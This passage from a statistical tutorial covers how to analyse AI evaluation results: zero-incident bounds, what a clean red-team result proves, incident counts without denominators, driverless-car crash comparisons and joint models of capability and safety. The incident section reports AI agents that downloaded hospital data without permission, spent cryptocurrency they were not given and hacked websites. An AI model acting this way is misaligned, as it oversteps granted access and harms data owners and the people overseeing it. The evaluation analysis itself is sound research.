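In the mixed-effects model, u_j removes the risk that the systems share, and w_ij allows the multiple to vary. Leaving out w_ij assumes ρ = 0. An analyst can test this assumption by checking whether B's share is close to 60% in each scenario, but only a few scenarios have enough incidents for the check to detect anything. Keeping the variation between pairings in the model, through w_ij or k, is therefore safer when the conclusion is about new scenarios. If the conclusion is only about these 20 scenarios, z is 2.0 even if the multiple varies, as long as one incident does not trigger another.

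### When there are no incidents

A count of zero gives a Poisson standard error of √0 = 0, which wrongly suggests certainty. It is better to find the highest rate that could plausibly have produced no incidents. If each of n independent trials has probability p of an incident, the chance of none is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper limit of about 3/n, known as the rule of three. For zero incidents in 520 trials, the limit is about 0.58%.

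Clustering raises the limit. A design effect of 5 reduces 520 trials to an effective 104, and 3/104 is 2.9%. This is only a rough guide, because the design effect describes the variance of an average, not the probability of seeing no incidents. Suppose the 520 trials were 52 prompts with ten attempts each. A beta-binomial model with the same design effect gives a limit of about 1.8%. If all ten attempts at a prompt always had the same outcome, the limit would be 5.6%. A result with no incidents doesn't show how correlated attempts at the same prompt are, so the analyst has to get the correlation from other data.

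The same reasoning applies to single scenarios. A caused no incidents in 100 runs of some scenarios, which is compatible with rates up to 3%, higher than its overall average of 2%. Partial pooling gives a more useful estimate. Under the negative binomial model, the expected number of incidents in another 100 runs of a scenario that had y is

(y + k)/(1 + k/μ)

With k = 0.47 and μ = 2, this is 0.4 for a scenario with no incidents and 10.1 for the one with 12.

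### What a clean result can establish

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean result should change someone's mind. In a red-team evaluation, testers try to provoke harmful outputs. Kaur compares two possibilities, that a system produces them at some rate p or at half that rate. Zero harmful outputs in n independent trials multiply the odds of the higher rate by

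[(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]^n

The table applies this to 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests.

| Higher rate p | Zero in 520 multiplies its odds by | Prompts needed to cut its odds tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.07 | 458 |
| 0.1% | 0.77 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 0.97 | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 0.997 | 460,514 |

A clean result on 520 prompts is therefore strong evidence against a harm rate of 1% but almost no evidence against one of 0.01%. Kaur concludes that current benchmarks are adequate for common harms but far too small for rare, catastrophic ones. This conclusion doesn't depend much on using half of p as the alternative, because comparing p with a rate of zero would only halve the number of prompts needed.

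For rare harms, one failure is more informative than a clean result. When the higher rate, p, is 0.1%, one harmful output in 520 multiplies the odds of that rate by 1.54, while none multiplies them by 0.77, which is a smaller change. When p is 1%, even one harmful output favours the lower rate, because we would expect about five at the higher rate. A reproducible failure also proves that the system can produce the output, which no number of clean results can rule out.

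These calculations assume that the test could have provoked the harm. Kaur recommends running the test on a system known to be unsafe, because if that system also passes, the test provides no evidence. A hundred prompts, each adapted to the last reply, count as one independent trial. A limit calculated from test prompts also does not establish a limit for what users ask. Kaur found that prompts within AdvBench resembled each other about three times as closely as they resembled real user queries, although such a benchmark may still be close to what attackers send.

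An unclear unit limits what readers can learn from Anthropic's report on Claude 2, a 2023 system. Claude 2 gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. Kaur calculates a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of such prompts. But Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many were harmful. If one harmful response was enough to flag a prompt, between 4 and 20 responses were harmful, or 0.24% to 1.2%. The rate per response is the one that matters to users, and the published figures leave a fivefold range for it even before allowing for chance.

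### Incident reports without a denominator

Evaluators know how many runs they made, but published reports of real incidents seldom include a comparable count. According to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI had described 19 cases of misbehaving agents on a public page by mid-October 2026. Several arose during OpenAI's own training and testing. One agent downloaded 24 years of hospital data from a government website without permission, and another spent cryptocurrency from a wallet that its testers had not given it.

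Nineteen cases could be a high or low rate, depending on the number of runs. Most took place in May or June, but OpenAI often discovered or disclosed them months later, so a low count for recent months may only mean that nobody has found the incidents yet. OpenAI has also extended its monitoring to all of its reinforcement learning and evaluation traffic, which could raise the count even if agents behave better.

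The count is also incomplete. *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites* (Nolan, 2026) describes attacks that outside researchers found and OpenAI had not disclosed. *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations of "misaligned agent activity" by September 26. This is consistent with the count of 19 cases, because a single case can involve many organizations. But switching from counting cases to counting organizations would make the count appear to rise fivefold.

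The expected number of reports is a product of three quantities:

reports = exposure × incident rate × probability that an incident gets reported

Report data alone cannot separate risk from detection, just as ratings from one rater per system cannot separate the rater's strictness from the system's quality. Even when exposure is known, reports could double because the risk doubled or because the detection rate doubled.

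*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) breaks the reporting probability into six stages. Someone has to notice the harm, recognise AI as the cause, keep a record and tell others, and a database then has to pick up the report and judge it relevant. If half of the incidents reaching each stage passed it, under 2% of all incidents would enter the database. Dramatic harms that affect articulate English speakers are more likely to be included than diffuse ones, so the database also misrepresents which kinds of incident are common.

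The AI Incident Database, a public collection drawn largely from the news, has these problems. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) found that one prolific contributor often submits most of the reports attached to an incident and stops when the articles contain nothing new or time runs out, so the number of reports does not even measure press attention. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) warns that public interest in AI raises both usage and reporting, which creates a misleading correlation between the two. Company figures such as account bans are biased differently, because they rise with spending on detection.

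### Duplicate reports and changing rules

Compulsory reporting solves only some of these problems. Since 2021 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, companies do not have to report how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel. One crash can also produce several reports, either because a company updates its report or because different companies report the same crash, and NHTSA warns that the number of reports "is not a meaningful safety metric."

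*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) started with 3,773 filings. Keeping one row per report left 3,336. Removing crashes in car parks and those without confirmed use of the automated system, then merging reports of the same crash, left 2,668 incidents. Duplication also distorts the dispersion ratio. If every crash produces two reports, the mean doubles and the variance quadruples, so the ratio doubles even though the crashes are the same.

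In June 2025, NHTSA added a minimum level of property damage for reporting less severe crashes, which lowers the count even if driving is no safer. It also stopped requiring reports from companies with no crashes that month. This saves paperwork but removes the zeros from the data, so a missing month could mean that a company drove without a crash or that it didn't drive at all.

Jang avoids needing the missing mileage by comparing kinds of crash. In the more serious rear-end collisions, driverless cars struck the vehicle in front 0.12 times as often as another vehicle struck them from behind (95% interval 0.05 to 0.23), compared with a ratio of 1 for human drivers. Both kinds of collision increase with distance, so mileage cancels in the same way as λ_j did above. The method assumes that distance alone determines how often a car gets hit. Sudden braking would violate this assumption by causing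 more collisions from behind, which would make the ratio too low. The comparison also cannot show whether driverless cars crash more or less often overall.

### Driverless cars with published mileage

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, does publish its exposure, which was 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It models crashes as Poisson counts and calculates exact Poisson intervals for its rates. It compares these rates with human rates using a binomial interval, the same conditioning method as in the comparison of A and B. The human benchmark gives more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most.

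On these figures, Waymo had about 183 crashes with a reported injury, 82% fewer than the roughly 1,024 the benchmark predicts. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes in both Los Angeles and Atlanta, because it had none in either city. The evidence for a reduction is much stronger in Los Angeles. At the human rate, we would expect about ten such crashes over Waymo's 67 million miles there, and the chance of seeing none is about one in 20,000. In Atlanta, we would expect 1.9 over 8.6 million miles, and the chance of seeing none is 15%.

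Researchers at an insurance-funded safety institute made a separate comparison for 2021 to 2024 in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). They reduced 1,692 federal records to 977 incidents. Because companies must report far smaller bumps than human drivers do, they then read the descriptions to judge which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. That left 64 crashes for driverless Waymo cars over about 50 million miles, a rate 0.32 times the human rate (95% interval 0.25 to 0.40).

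This interval is about as wide as a Poisson calculation from 64 crashes would give, so it does not allow for variation between cities. Waymo's rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix, 71% below in Los Angeles, 35% below in San Francisco and 3% above in Austin. The Austin figure is based on two crashes and means little, but San Francisco had 25 crashes, compared with the 13 or so that a constant ratio would predict. The dispersion ratio across the four cities is about 6. Widening the interval to account for this gives roughly 0.18 to 0.58, which is still well below 1. Four cities are too few for a precise correction, and Teoh and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to new locations.

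Some of the variation may come from reporting rules instead of driving. The damage threshold for reporting a crash is $300 in Arizona and $1,000 in California, which raises the human rate in Phoenix. Waymo's rate of crashes with injuries was 76% to 81% lower than the human rate in all three of the larger cities, though this is based on only 14 crashes in total.

The choice of benchmark adds uncertainty that neither interval includes. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human benchmark of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues calculate a rate of 1.27. Waymo's correction for unreported injuries raises its benchmark by a factor of about 1.5, which explains nearly all of the difference between the two benchmarks in Phoenix. Most of the remaining gap in San Francisco is probably because Waymo weights its benchmark towards the busy streets where it drives, while Teoh and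 colleagues use the whole urban area. Both comparisons favour Waymo, but the estimated size of its advantage depends on which human miles count as comparable.

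## Combining pass/fail, graded and count results in one model

Suppose system A passes 60% of its coding attempts and system B passes 52%. In the written part, 60% of A's answers and 66% of B's earn a 4 or higher. A causes 40 safety incidents and B causes 60. A is ahead on coding and safety but behind on writing. A joint model fits all three parts at once, so a system's results on one part can make the estimates for another more precise. The strictest version of the model gives each system a single score.

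### Three equations linked by system effects

For system i, prompt j and rater r, the joint model has one equation for each kind of result:

ln(p_ij/(1−p_ij)) = β₁ + a_i + u_j

logit P(grade ≤ k) = c_k − (b_i + u′_j + v_ij − s_r)

ln μ_ij = ln E_ij + β₃ − d_i + u″_j + w_ij

The equations are the logistic, cumulative and negative binomial models from earlier sections. The new terms are the system effects a_i for coding, b_i for writing and d_i for safety. The three parts use different prompts (coding tasks, written prompts and agent scenarios), so each has its own prompt effects with their own spread. Only the graded part has a rater term, because software checks the code and logs record the incidents. If an AI judge decided what counts as an incident, the third equation would need a rater term too.

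The same systems appear in all three parts, and the model links the parts through them:

(a_i, b_i, d_i) drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and covariance matrix Σ

Σ contains three variances and three correlations. Earlier models used fixed effects for A and B, but this one uses random system effects because a correlation describes a population of systems. If all the correlations are zero, the joint model splits into three separate models, and fitting them together has no benefit.

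A correlation of 0.7 between coding and safety would mean that a system above the median in coding has a 75% chance of also being above the median in safety. This applies to the underlying effects, not the observed results. Chen, Chakraborty and Bhadra (2026), in *Covariate-dependent Joint Modeling of Multivariate Ordinal Preferences*, point out that dependence is easy to specify on a latent scale but hard to translate into dependence between observed grades. They model the observed grades directly, for data in which people rate one answer on several qualities, such as helpfulness and verbosity.

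### Precedents in medical statistics

Medical researchers use joint models when they measure several outcomes for each patient. *Pairwise joint modeling of clustered and high-dimensional outcomes with covariate missingness*, a paper on the care of children with pneumonia, gives the general form. Each outcome has its own link function, the random effects share one joint distribution, and the outcomes are independent given those effects. *Analysis of multivariate longitudinal kidney function outcomes using generalized linear mixed models* covers both versions discussed here, one in which the outcomes share a random effect and one in which each outcome has its own.

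The mathematics is no obstacle to a joint model of AI results, because statisticians have already combined most pairs of outcome types. *Longitudinal Joint Modelling of Ordinal and Overdispersed Count Outcomes* links an ordinal model to a Poisson or negative binomial model through their random intercepts. *A joint model of correlated ordinal and continuous variables* (2024) links grades to continuous measurements, and *Bayesian nonparametric models for spatially indexed data of mixed type* (2014) handles counts, binomial results and continuous measurements together.

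The obstacle to using a joint model for AI evaluations is the small number of units. Each system takes the place of a patient, and while a medical study may have hundreds of patients, many AI evaluations compare fewer than ten systems. No published AI evaluation seems to have fitted passes, grades and incident counts in one joint model. In the nearest work, *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) combines pass/fail results with the probabilities that LLMs assign to the correct option in a multiple-choice question.

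### One trait with three loadings

A stricter model replaces the three system effects with a single latent trait θ:

a_i = λ₁θ_i, b_i = λ₂θ_i, d_i = λ₃θ_i

The loadings λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃ describe how strongly each kind of result depends on the trait. This version gives each system one score, but it assumes that every correlation between system effects is exactly 1 or −1. If all the loadings are positive, a system that codes better than another must also write better and cause fewer incidents. The model would then rule out a truly mixed pattern for A and B and have to attribute B's lead in writing to chance.

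Most analysts would relax this by adding a deviation for each outcome, so that a_i = λ₁θ_i + δ_i and so on. With three outcomes, however, the relaxed model has three loadings and three deviation variances, which is as many parameters as Σ has. We can often solve for the loadings exactly. If r₁₂, r₁₃ and r₂₃ are the correlations and each system effect has variance 1, then

λ₁² = r₁₂r₁₃/r₂₃

Correlations of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 give loadings of 0.92, 0.76 and 0.65. Many other sets of three correlations also have an exact solution, so a good fit is little evidence that one trait exists. Some sets have no solution. For example, correlations of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4 would need a loading above 1, which would give that outcome's deviation a negative variance. There is also no solution if better coding correlates with better writing and fewer incidents, but better writing correlates with more incidents. A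 proper test of the relaxed model needs at least four outcomes.

### Signs, origin and unit of the latent scale

Reversing the sign of every θ and every λ leaves all predictions unchanged, so the data do not determine which end of the scale is good, and the analyst has to fix the sign of one loading. As with the latent scale for grades, the origin and unit are arbitrary too, a point that *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) makes. The usual solution, which *CalibratedRubric* (2026) adopts, is to give θ a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A score of 1 then means one standard deviation above the average of the systems in the analysis, so the same system can get a different score when the analyst adds or removes others.

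Coding every result so that higher is better, as the minus sign before d_i does, makes the output easier to read but does not guarantee positive loadings. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks on which a high score always meant good behaviour. Systems that did well at refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether they answer harmless requests that look harmful. Its correlations with two of the refusal benchmarks were between −0.67 and −0.77. The trait these benchmarks share is strictness, and a system is not simply safer for having more or less of it.

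Some models force all loadings to be positive and equal. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) used one of these, so it reversed the scores of privacy and unsafe-behaviour benchmarks that correlated negatively with capability. Reversing scores is reasonable for testing whether two benchmarks measure related things, but in a combined score it would reward worse privacy. An analyst who wants a combined score should therefore decide in advance which direction counts as better on each benchmark, and allow negative loadings.

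### Log-odds, grade units and log rates

The coefficients in the three equations have different units. A coefficient of 0.7 doubles the odds of a pass or of a better grade, but for incidents it doubles or halves the rate. With the earlier cutpoints, the same coefficient raises a mean grade of 3.00 to about 3.47.

The models for pass/fail and graded results both use log-odds, but their units still differ because the size of a log-odds coefficient depends on the noise and on which random effects the equation contains. In the earlier coding example, a coefficient of 0.7 for a typical task fell to about 0.36 after averaging over tasks of varying difficulty. Averaging does not shrink a log rate ratio, so an analyst who adds a coding coefficient to an incident coefficient will get a different total depending on whether the estimates are conditional or marginal.

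Loadings put the different types of result on a common scale. If λ₁ is 1.4 and λ₃ is 0.7, a difference of one standard deviation in the trait corresponds to a difference of 1.4 in the log-odds of a pass and 0.7 in the log incident rate. The loadings describe how results vary together across systems, which does not establish that quadrupling the odds of passing a coding task is worth as much as halving the number of deleted files.

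### Conditions for pooling

A joint model can estimate how two outcomes are correlated only from systems that have results for both. If one group of systems has only coding results and another has only incident counts, the data provide no information about the correlation between coding and safety. A system missing one outcome can stay in the analysis, but it doesn't help estimate correlations involving that outcome.

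The versions and settings also have to match. A coding score from version 1.2 and an incident count from version 2.0 come from two different systems, and the same can be true of results from one version run at high reasoning effort for one part and low effort for the other. Takayama and Shimizu show how much even the method of recording an answer can matter. They combined results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 57 subjects, from two public leaderboards. One had probabilities for 6,465 systems, the other had pass/fail results for 57 systems, and another 22 systems appeared on both.

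Those 22 systems tended to look more able on the pass/fail leaderboard, probably mostly because of the form of the result. A system that gives the correct option a probability of 60% on every question averages 60% when scored by probability, but 100% when scored pass/fail if it always picks its most probable option. When Takayama and Shimizu converted the probabilities to passes and failures in this way, average scores came much closer to those on the other leaderboard, although differences remained for individual systems and subjects. Without systems on both leaderboards, an analyst might have concluded that the 57 pass/fail systems were better.

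The last condition is having a reason to think that the outcomes reflect one property. For example, "capability at office work" might cover coding and writing. "Overall quality" is weaker because almost anything desirable could count towards it, so no result could show that a measure did not belong. A single score requires a common property, but the correlated model does not, since it only estimates how the effects relate.

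### How many systems a correlation needs

Comparing two systems, A and B, gives one difference for each of the three kinds of result, but no usable correlation between the kinds. Any two points lie on a straight line, so every correlation calculated from A and B is exactly 1 or −1. A Bayesian program will still produce an estimate and an interval, but they will mostly reflect the prior, however many times each system is run.

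With more systems, the usual approximation, due to Ronald Fisher, transforms the correlation r to ½ ln[(1+r)/(1−r)]. The transformed value has a standard error of 1/√(n−3) for n independent systems. For an observed correlation of 0.7, the 95% intervals are:

| Systems | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 6 | −0.26 to 0.96 |
| 10 | 0.13 to 0.92 |
| 22 | 0.39 to 0.87 |
| 50 | 0.52 to 0.82 |
| 100 | 0.58 to 0.79 |

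With six systems, the evidence is compatible with anything from a modest trade-off to almost perfect agreement. These intervals also don't account for measurement error, which pulls an ordinary correlation towards zero. If only 80% of the variance in coding scores and 60% of the variance in incident rates reflects real differences between systems, a true correlation of 0.7 will appear as 0.7 × √(0.8 × 0.6), or about 0.48. A joint model corrects for this, but the correction widens the interval.

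The effective number of systems can be much smaller than the number tested, because many are variants of one another. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call this pseudo-replication in *AI Cartography*. Many entries on the leaderboard they studied are modified copies of a few base systems, so treating them as independent exaggerates precision.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation that nearly vanished when more systems were added. Among the first seven systems, those that were better at recognising harmless agent records in one safety benchmark tended to do worse on AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks. The rank correlation was −0.64 with those seven systems and 0.02 with 18. By Fisher's formula, the interval for the first result runs from about −0.94 to 0.22, so those data did not rule out a correlation of zero.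 A quarter of random sets of seven drawn from the 18 had correlations of at least 0.5 in either direction. The result for 18 was also unstable, because removing one developer's systems could move it as low as −0.22 or as high as 0.39.

### How pooling sets the weights

A one-trait model weights outcomes automatically. If d_m is A's lead over B on outcome m and s_m is its standard error, the estimated lead on the trait is approximately

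Σ(λ_m d_m/s_m²) / Σ(λ_m²/s_m²)

Outcomes get more weight when they are more precise or have higher loadings. The table gives invented leads for A, where positive numbers favour A. All loadings are 1. The last column shows the results if the evaluators use 400 written prompts instead of 40, which reduces the standard error for writing from 0.30 to 0.095.

| Part | A's lead | Standard error | Weight with 40 prompts | Weight with 400 prompts |
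|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.70 | 0.30 | 35% | 8% |
| Writing | −0.30 | 0.30 | 35% | 85% |
| Incidents | 0.41 | 0.33 | 29% | 7% |
| Combined lead | | | 0.26 | −0.17 |

The combined result now favors B instead of A, even though neither system has changed and the lead on each part is the same as before. This would be correct if a single trait determined all the results, because the written part would then be by far the best measure of that trait. But if coding, writing and safety are partly separate, how the evaluators spent their testing budget has determined which one counts most.

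Adding outcome-specific deviations makes the weights more equal. If the difference in these deviations between the two systems has a variance of 0.25 for every outcome, the weights with 400 prompts become 31%, 40% and 29%, and A leads again by 0.21. But the standard error is now 0.32, so we can't be confident that A is better. We also can't check whether 0.25 is the right variance with only two systems.

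The form of the result also affects the weights. According to *CalibratedRubric*, a graded item with L grades can carry up to L−1 times as much total information about a trait as a pass/fail item that is equally sensitive to it. Grading an answer from 1 to 5 instead of pass/fail could therefore increase its influence up to fourfold, but reaching this maximum would require clearly separated grades.

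Items that do not follow the common trait have little or no influence on its estimate. In Takayama and Shimizu's analysis, a system's ability estimate depends on an average that weights each question by its discrimination, which is how sharply success on it rises with ability. They fitted each subject separately, and in high school mathematics 121 of the 270 questions had a discrimination of zero and so had no effect on the estimate. Giving no weight to badly written questions is sensible, but in a safety evaluation the same rule would give almost no weight to a dangerous behaviour unrelated to general ability.

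Automatic weights are also only as accurate as the assumed variances. Takayama and Shimizu gave a probability and a pass/fail result equal weight, although probabilities are less noisy. For the 22 systems on both leaderboards, adding the pass/fail results to the probabilities made the ability estimates less precise. In their simulations, adding systems with pass/fail results to a sample of systems with probabilities at first worsened the estimates of question difficulty and discrimination.

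### Coding and reasoning in HiBayES

We have to choose weights even when every result is a pass or a fail. Luettgau and colleagues estimated the overall performance of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 system, from two domains. Claude passed 47% of 1,257 coding items and 84% of 6,768 reasoning items.

| Method | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Pool all 8,025 items | 78% |
| Average the two domains | 66% |
| Average the log-odds of the two domains | 68% |
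| Average coding and the two reasoning benchmarks equally | 72% |

Pooling gives the reasoning domain about five-sixths of the weight because its benchmarks happen to have more questions. Luettgau and colleagues object to this, and their mixed-effects model puts the overall estimate midway between the domains. Equal weighting is still a choice, and its result depends on how the domains are divided. The reasoning domain consists of two reading tests, BoolQ and RACE-H, and counting each as its own domain would raise the average to 72%.

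The overall figure is precise if it means the average of coding and reasoning, because both samples are large. If it means the average over a population of domains that might also include law, medicine and planning, it rests on only two observations. The usual 95% interval for a mean, applied to 47% and 84%, is then 66% plus or minus 235 percentage points, which covers every possible score. The spread between domains is just as uncertain. With two domains, the 95% interval for the standard deviation runs from 0.4 to 32 times the estimate, compared with 0.5 to 6.3 times for three raters.

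Luettgau and colleagues get a usable interval because their model has informative priors. Its prior for the standard deviation between domains, on the log-odds scale, puts 95% of the probability below 0.2, but the two observed domains have a standard deviation of 1.26. This conflict is so strong that the most probable value under the model is about 0.35, which neither the prior nor the data supports. The two domain estimates are barely affected, because each is based on more than a thousand items. But a claim about new domains would depend heavily on the prior, and a wider prior would better reflect how little we can learn from two domains.

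### General and specific traits in AI Cartography

With thousands of systems, analysts can test whether one trait is enough. Hardy and colleagues used pass/fail results for more than 4,000 entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which covered six benchmarks. Their preferred model is called bifactor, because each item depends on two traits:

P(pass) = logistic(a_j0 θ_i0 + a_jk θ_ik − b_j)

Here θ_i0 is system i's general trait, θ_ik is its trait specific to benchmark k, and b_j is the difficulty of item j. The two a coefficients are loadings. A second layer predicts the traits from the system's size and type of training, with a random effect for the contributor who submitted it to allow for similarities between related systems.

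Hardy and colleagues compared six structures. They measured prediction by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen pass above a randomly chosen failure. On held-out results, the bifactor model scored 0.95 and a model with only a general trait scored 0.90. A model with six unrelated traits also scored 0.95, but it fitted the correlations between items less well. A model with six correlated traits, the structure closest to the joint model above, scored only 0.73. Hardy and colleagues warn that flexible structures can fit accidental patterns, and some still fitted well after the team assigned items to benchmarks at random.

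The specific traits show differences that a single score would hide. Using a chat template, which formats prompts as a conversation, was associated with a much higher score on the trait specific to instruction following (1.82 units) and a lower score on the trait specific to MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories (−1.03). The MuSR estimate was much less stable across repeated analyses.

The rankings by general trait and by leaderboard score had a rank correlation of 0.86, but only one system in the leaderboard's top 1% was also in the top 1% by general trait. Hardy and colleagues attribute such changes to noise in the leaderboard. They may also occur partly because many systems near the top have similar scores, so any change of weights will reorder them. The choice of model hardly affects a broad comparison but can decide which system ranks first.

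*AI Cartography* shows that large joint models with random effects are feasible for AI results. It does not test whether passes, grades and incidents should be modelled together, because it uses only pass/fail results from capability tests.

### Whether capability and safety share a trait

One objection to a single score is that being good at a task and avoiding harm may be unrelated or even conflict. Desai and colleagues tested whether different benchmarks measure the same trait, using 53 systems and 56 benchmarks, eight of which they later excluded. For pairs of benchmarks with pass/fail items, they fitted one model with a shared trait and another with separate traits, then compared how well the two predicted held-out answers.

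Fitting separate traits improved the AUC by 0.012 on average for pairs of capability benchmarks and 0.032 for pairs of safety benchmarks about the same concept. The largest improvement, 0.062, was for refusal paired with over-refusal. Safety benchmarks thus had less in common with each other than capability benchmarks did. But ethics benchmarks shared a trait with capability benchmarks about as well as capability benchmarks did with each other, perhaps because ethics questions require reasoning. So whether safety and capability share a trait depends on which safety test the evaluator uses.

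Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also found that safety has more than one dimension. Across 134 systems, a single factor fitted badly and explained 47% of the variance in their eight benchmarks, while three factors explained 77%. They interpret the three factors as strictness in refusing, truthfulness, and caution about harm that depends on context. Strictness was practically uncorrelated with truthfulness (0.01) but had a correlation of 0.65 with contextual caution.

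The correlation between capability and other results can also change with the set of systems. Wang and colleagues measured capability with two knowledge tests. Across 20 systems, capability had a rank correlation of 0.60 with success at customer-service tasks. Its correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios was −0.44 across 21 systems, but −0.16 after they expanded the set to 40. The interval for the change included zero, so we cannot tell whether newer systems differ or the first estimate was off by chance.

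AgentHarm scores a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a system may score well because it refuses or because it is incapable. Incident counts have a similar problem. An agent that gives up after two steps will delete few files, and its low count will make capability and safety appear to conflict. Measuring exposure in actions instead of runs would remove part of this effect.

Conversely, two sets of results can appear to reflect a shared trait when they share only a scoring method. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks with the same score format, such as multiple choice or grading by an AI judge, ranked systems more similarly. Format predicted similarity more strongly (coefficient of 0.275) than the concept a benchmark was supposed to measure (0.138). In the invented evaluation, the evaluators use only pass/fail marks for code, grades for writing and counts for incidents. A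 weak correlation between coding and writing could therefore be due to the skills or the formats, and no model could distinguish the two explanations. Having the raters grade some of the code, and checking some written answers for factual errors, would help to separate them.

Even a real correlation can mislead when the system of interest is an exception to it. Suppose coding and safety have a correlation of 0.7 across systems, and one system's coding ability is 2 standard deviations above average. Without any incident data, the joint model predicts that its safety is 1.4 standard deviations above average. Suppose its incident record is then found to be 1 standard deviation worse than average, measured with an error variance of 0.5. A separate model with partial pooling estimates its safety at −0.67. The joint model estimates 0.19, slightly better than average, because the coding results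 outweigh the incidents.

If the correlation holds for this system, the joint estimate is modestly better on average, with a standard error of 0.50 instead of 0.58. But a safety evaluation should detect systems that are both highly capable and dangerous, and the joint model lowers the estimated incident rate for such a system. For a release decision, it is safer to estimate incident rates without using capability scores.

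### Alternatives to a joint model

With two systems, the most defensible approach is to fit a separate model for each of the three outcomes and report the results side by side. A's pass rate on coding attempts is 8 percentage points higher than the other system's, its share of answers graded 4 or higher is 6 points lower, and it causes 1 fewer incident per 100 runs. Readers can see that the systems have different strengths, and no outcome affects the estimate for another.

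If a decision requires one number, an analyst can standardize the three differences and average them. Dividing each difference by its standard error inflates the differences for the parts with the most testing, as in the example with 400 prompts. Dividing by the standard deviation between systems avoids that, but it requires enough systems to estimate the standard deviation, and the result depends on which systems are included. Including several systems that can hardly code would increase the spread in coding and shrink A's standardized lead, although A and B had not changed.

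Another option is to convert every result to pass/fail, where a pass is a correct program, an answer graded 4 or higher, or a run without incidents. The three pass rates are easy to understand, but rare harms barely affect their average. If no run has more than one incident, A completes 98% of its runs without one and B 97%. A's advantage is only 1 percentage point, although B causes 1.5 times as many incidents. On the log-odds scale the difference is 0.42, almost the same as the difference in log rates. Converting grades to pass/fail also discards information, as described earlier.

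Declared weights make the trade-off explicit. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) presents software that applies such weights to rubrics with pass/fail, ordered and unordered criteria. Each verdict gets a value from 0 to 1 and each criterion a weight, which can be negative for a penalty. The software divides the weighted sum by the total of the positive weights and limits the resulting score to between 0 and 1. That limit can hide serious failures, because once penalties have reduced a score to 0, further penalties have no effect. Assigning values to ordered grades also brings back assumptions about the distances between them.

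For A and B, a company might decide that one incident per 100 runs is as bad as losing 5 points on either of the other measures. A's advantage is then

8 − 6 + 5 × 1 = 7 points

If the standard errors are 3.5 points, 6 points and 0.8 incidents per 100 runs, and the errors are independent, the standard error of the total is about 8 points. The company cannot yet tell which system is better for its purposes. A company that needs only writing would leave out the coding term and prefer B, unless it considers one incident per 100 runs worse than losing 6 points in writing. The two companies can use the same estimates and state explicitly how their weights differ.

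| Method | What determines the weights | Systems needed | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models | The reader | 2 | No single ranking |
| Standardized differences | Test size or spread between systems | 2, or many if dividing by the spread | Depends on the design or comparison group |
| Common pass thresholds | Thresholds and how common failures are | 2 | Rare harms nearly vanish |
| Declared weights | The decision maker | 2 | Disagreement over the weights |
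| Correlated system effects | No single score | Dozens | Capability can mask poor safety |
| One shared trait | Precision and loadings | Dozens | The trait may not exist |

Correlated system effects are worth estimating when an evaluator has dozens of reasonably independent systems and wants to know how capability and safety are related. They can also help predict a result that is missing or expensive to obtain. A one-trait score is easier to defend when the tests all measure one skill than when they cover a mixture of skills and harms. When comparing only A and B, an evaluator who wants to combine the outcomes has to use declared weights, because two systems are too few to estimate how the outcomes are related.

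## Fitting, checking and reporting the models

An analyst who plans separate models for coding, writing and incidents should start with one of them. For the coding results, the first model needs only a fixed effect for the system and a random effect for the task. The work then follows this order:

1. Simulate results from the priors and see whether they look possible.
2. Fit the model.
3. Check that the software has reached a stable answer.
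4. Simulate new datasets from the fitted model and compare them with the real one.
5. Add one term, such as a random effect for each pairing of system and task, and repeat the steps.

If a problem appears after step 5, the analyst knows which term caused it. *How to Diagnose and Resolve Convergence Problems*, a guide to the widely used Bayesian analysis program Stan, also advises fixing a small model's problems before enlarging it.

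The final model still needs every random effect that the design calls for. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six small LLMs on the same 1,497 questions from 14 subjects. The first model had a random effect for subject but none for question, and the standard error of a difference between two LLMs was 1.57 percentage points. Adding the question effect reduced this to 1.30, close to the 1.28 from comparing the LLMs question by question.

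### Simulating from the priors

A prior describes which parameter values are plausible before the data come in. Priors on the log-odds scale are hard to judge by eye. With a normal prior for the average log-odds and a standard deviation of 10, about 65% of simulated pass rates are below 1% or above 99%, even though the prior looks uninformative. With a standard deviation of 1.5, 95% of simulated pass rates lie between 5% and 95%. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), a study of AI-written explanations, uses this narrower prior for its fixed effects.

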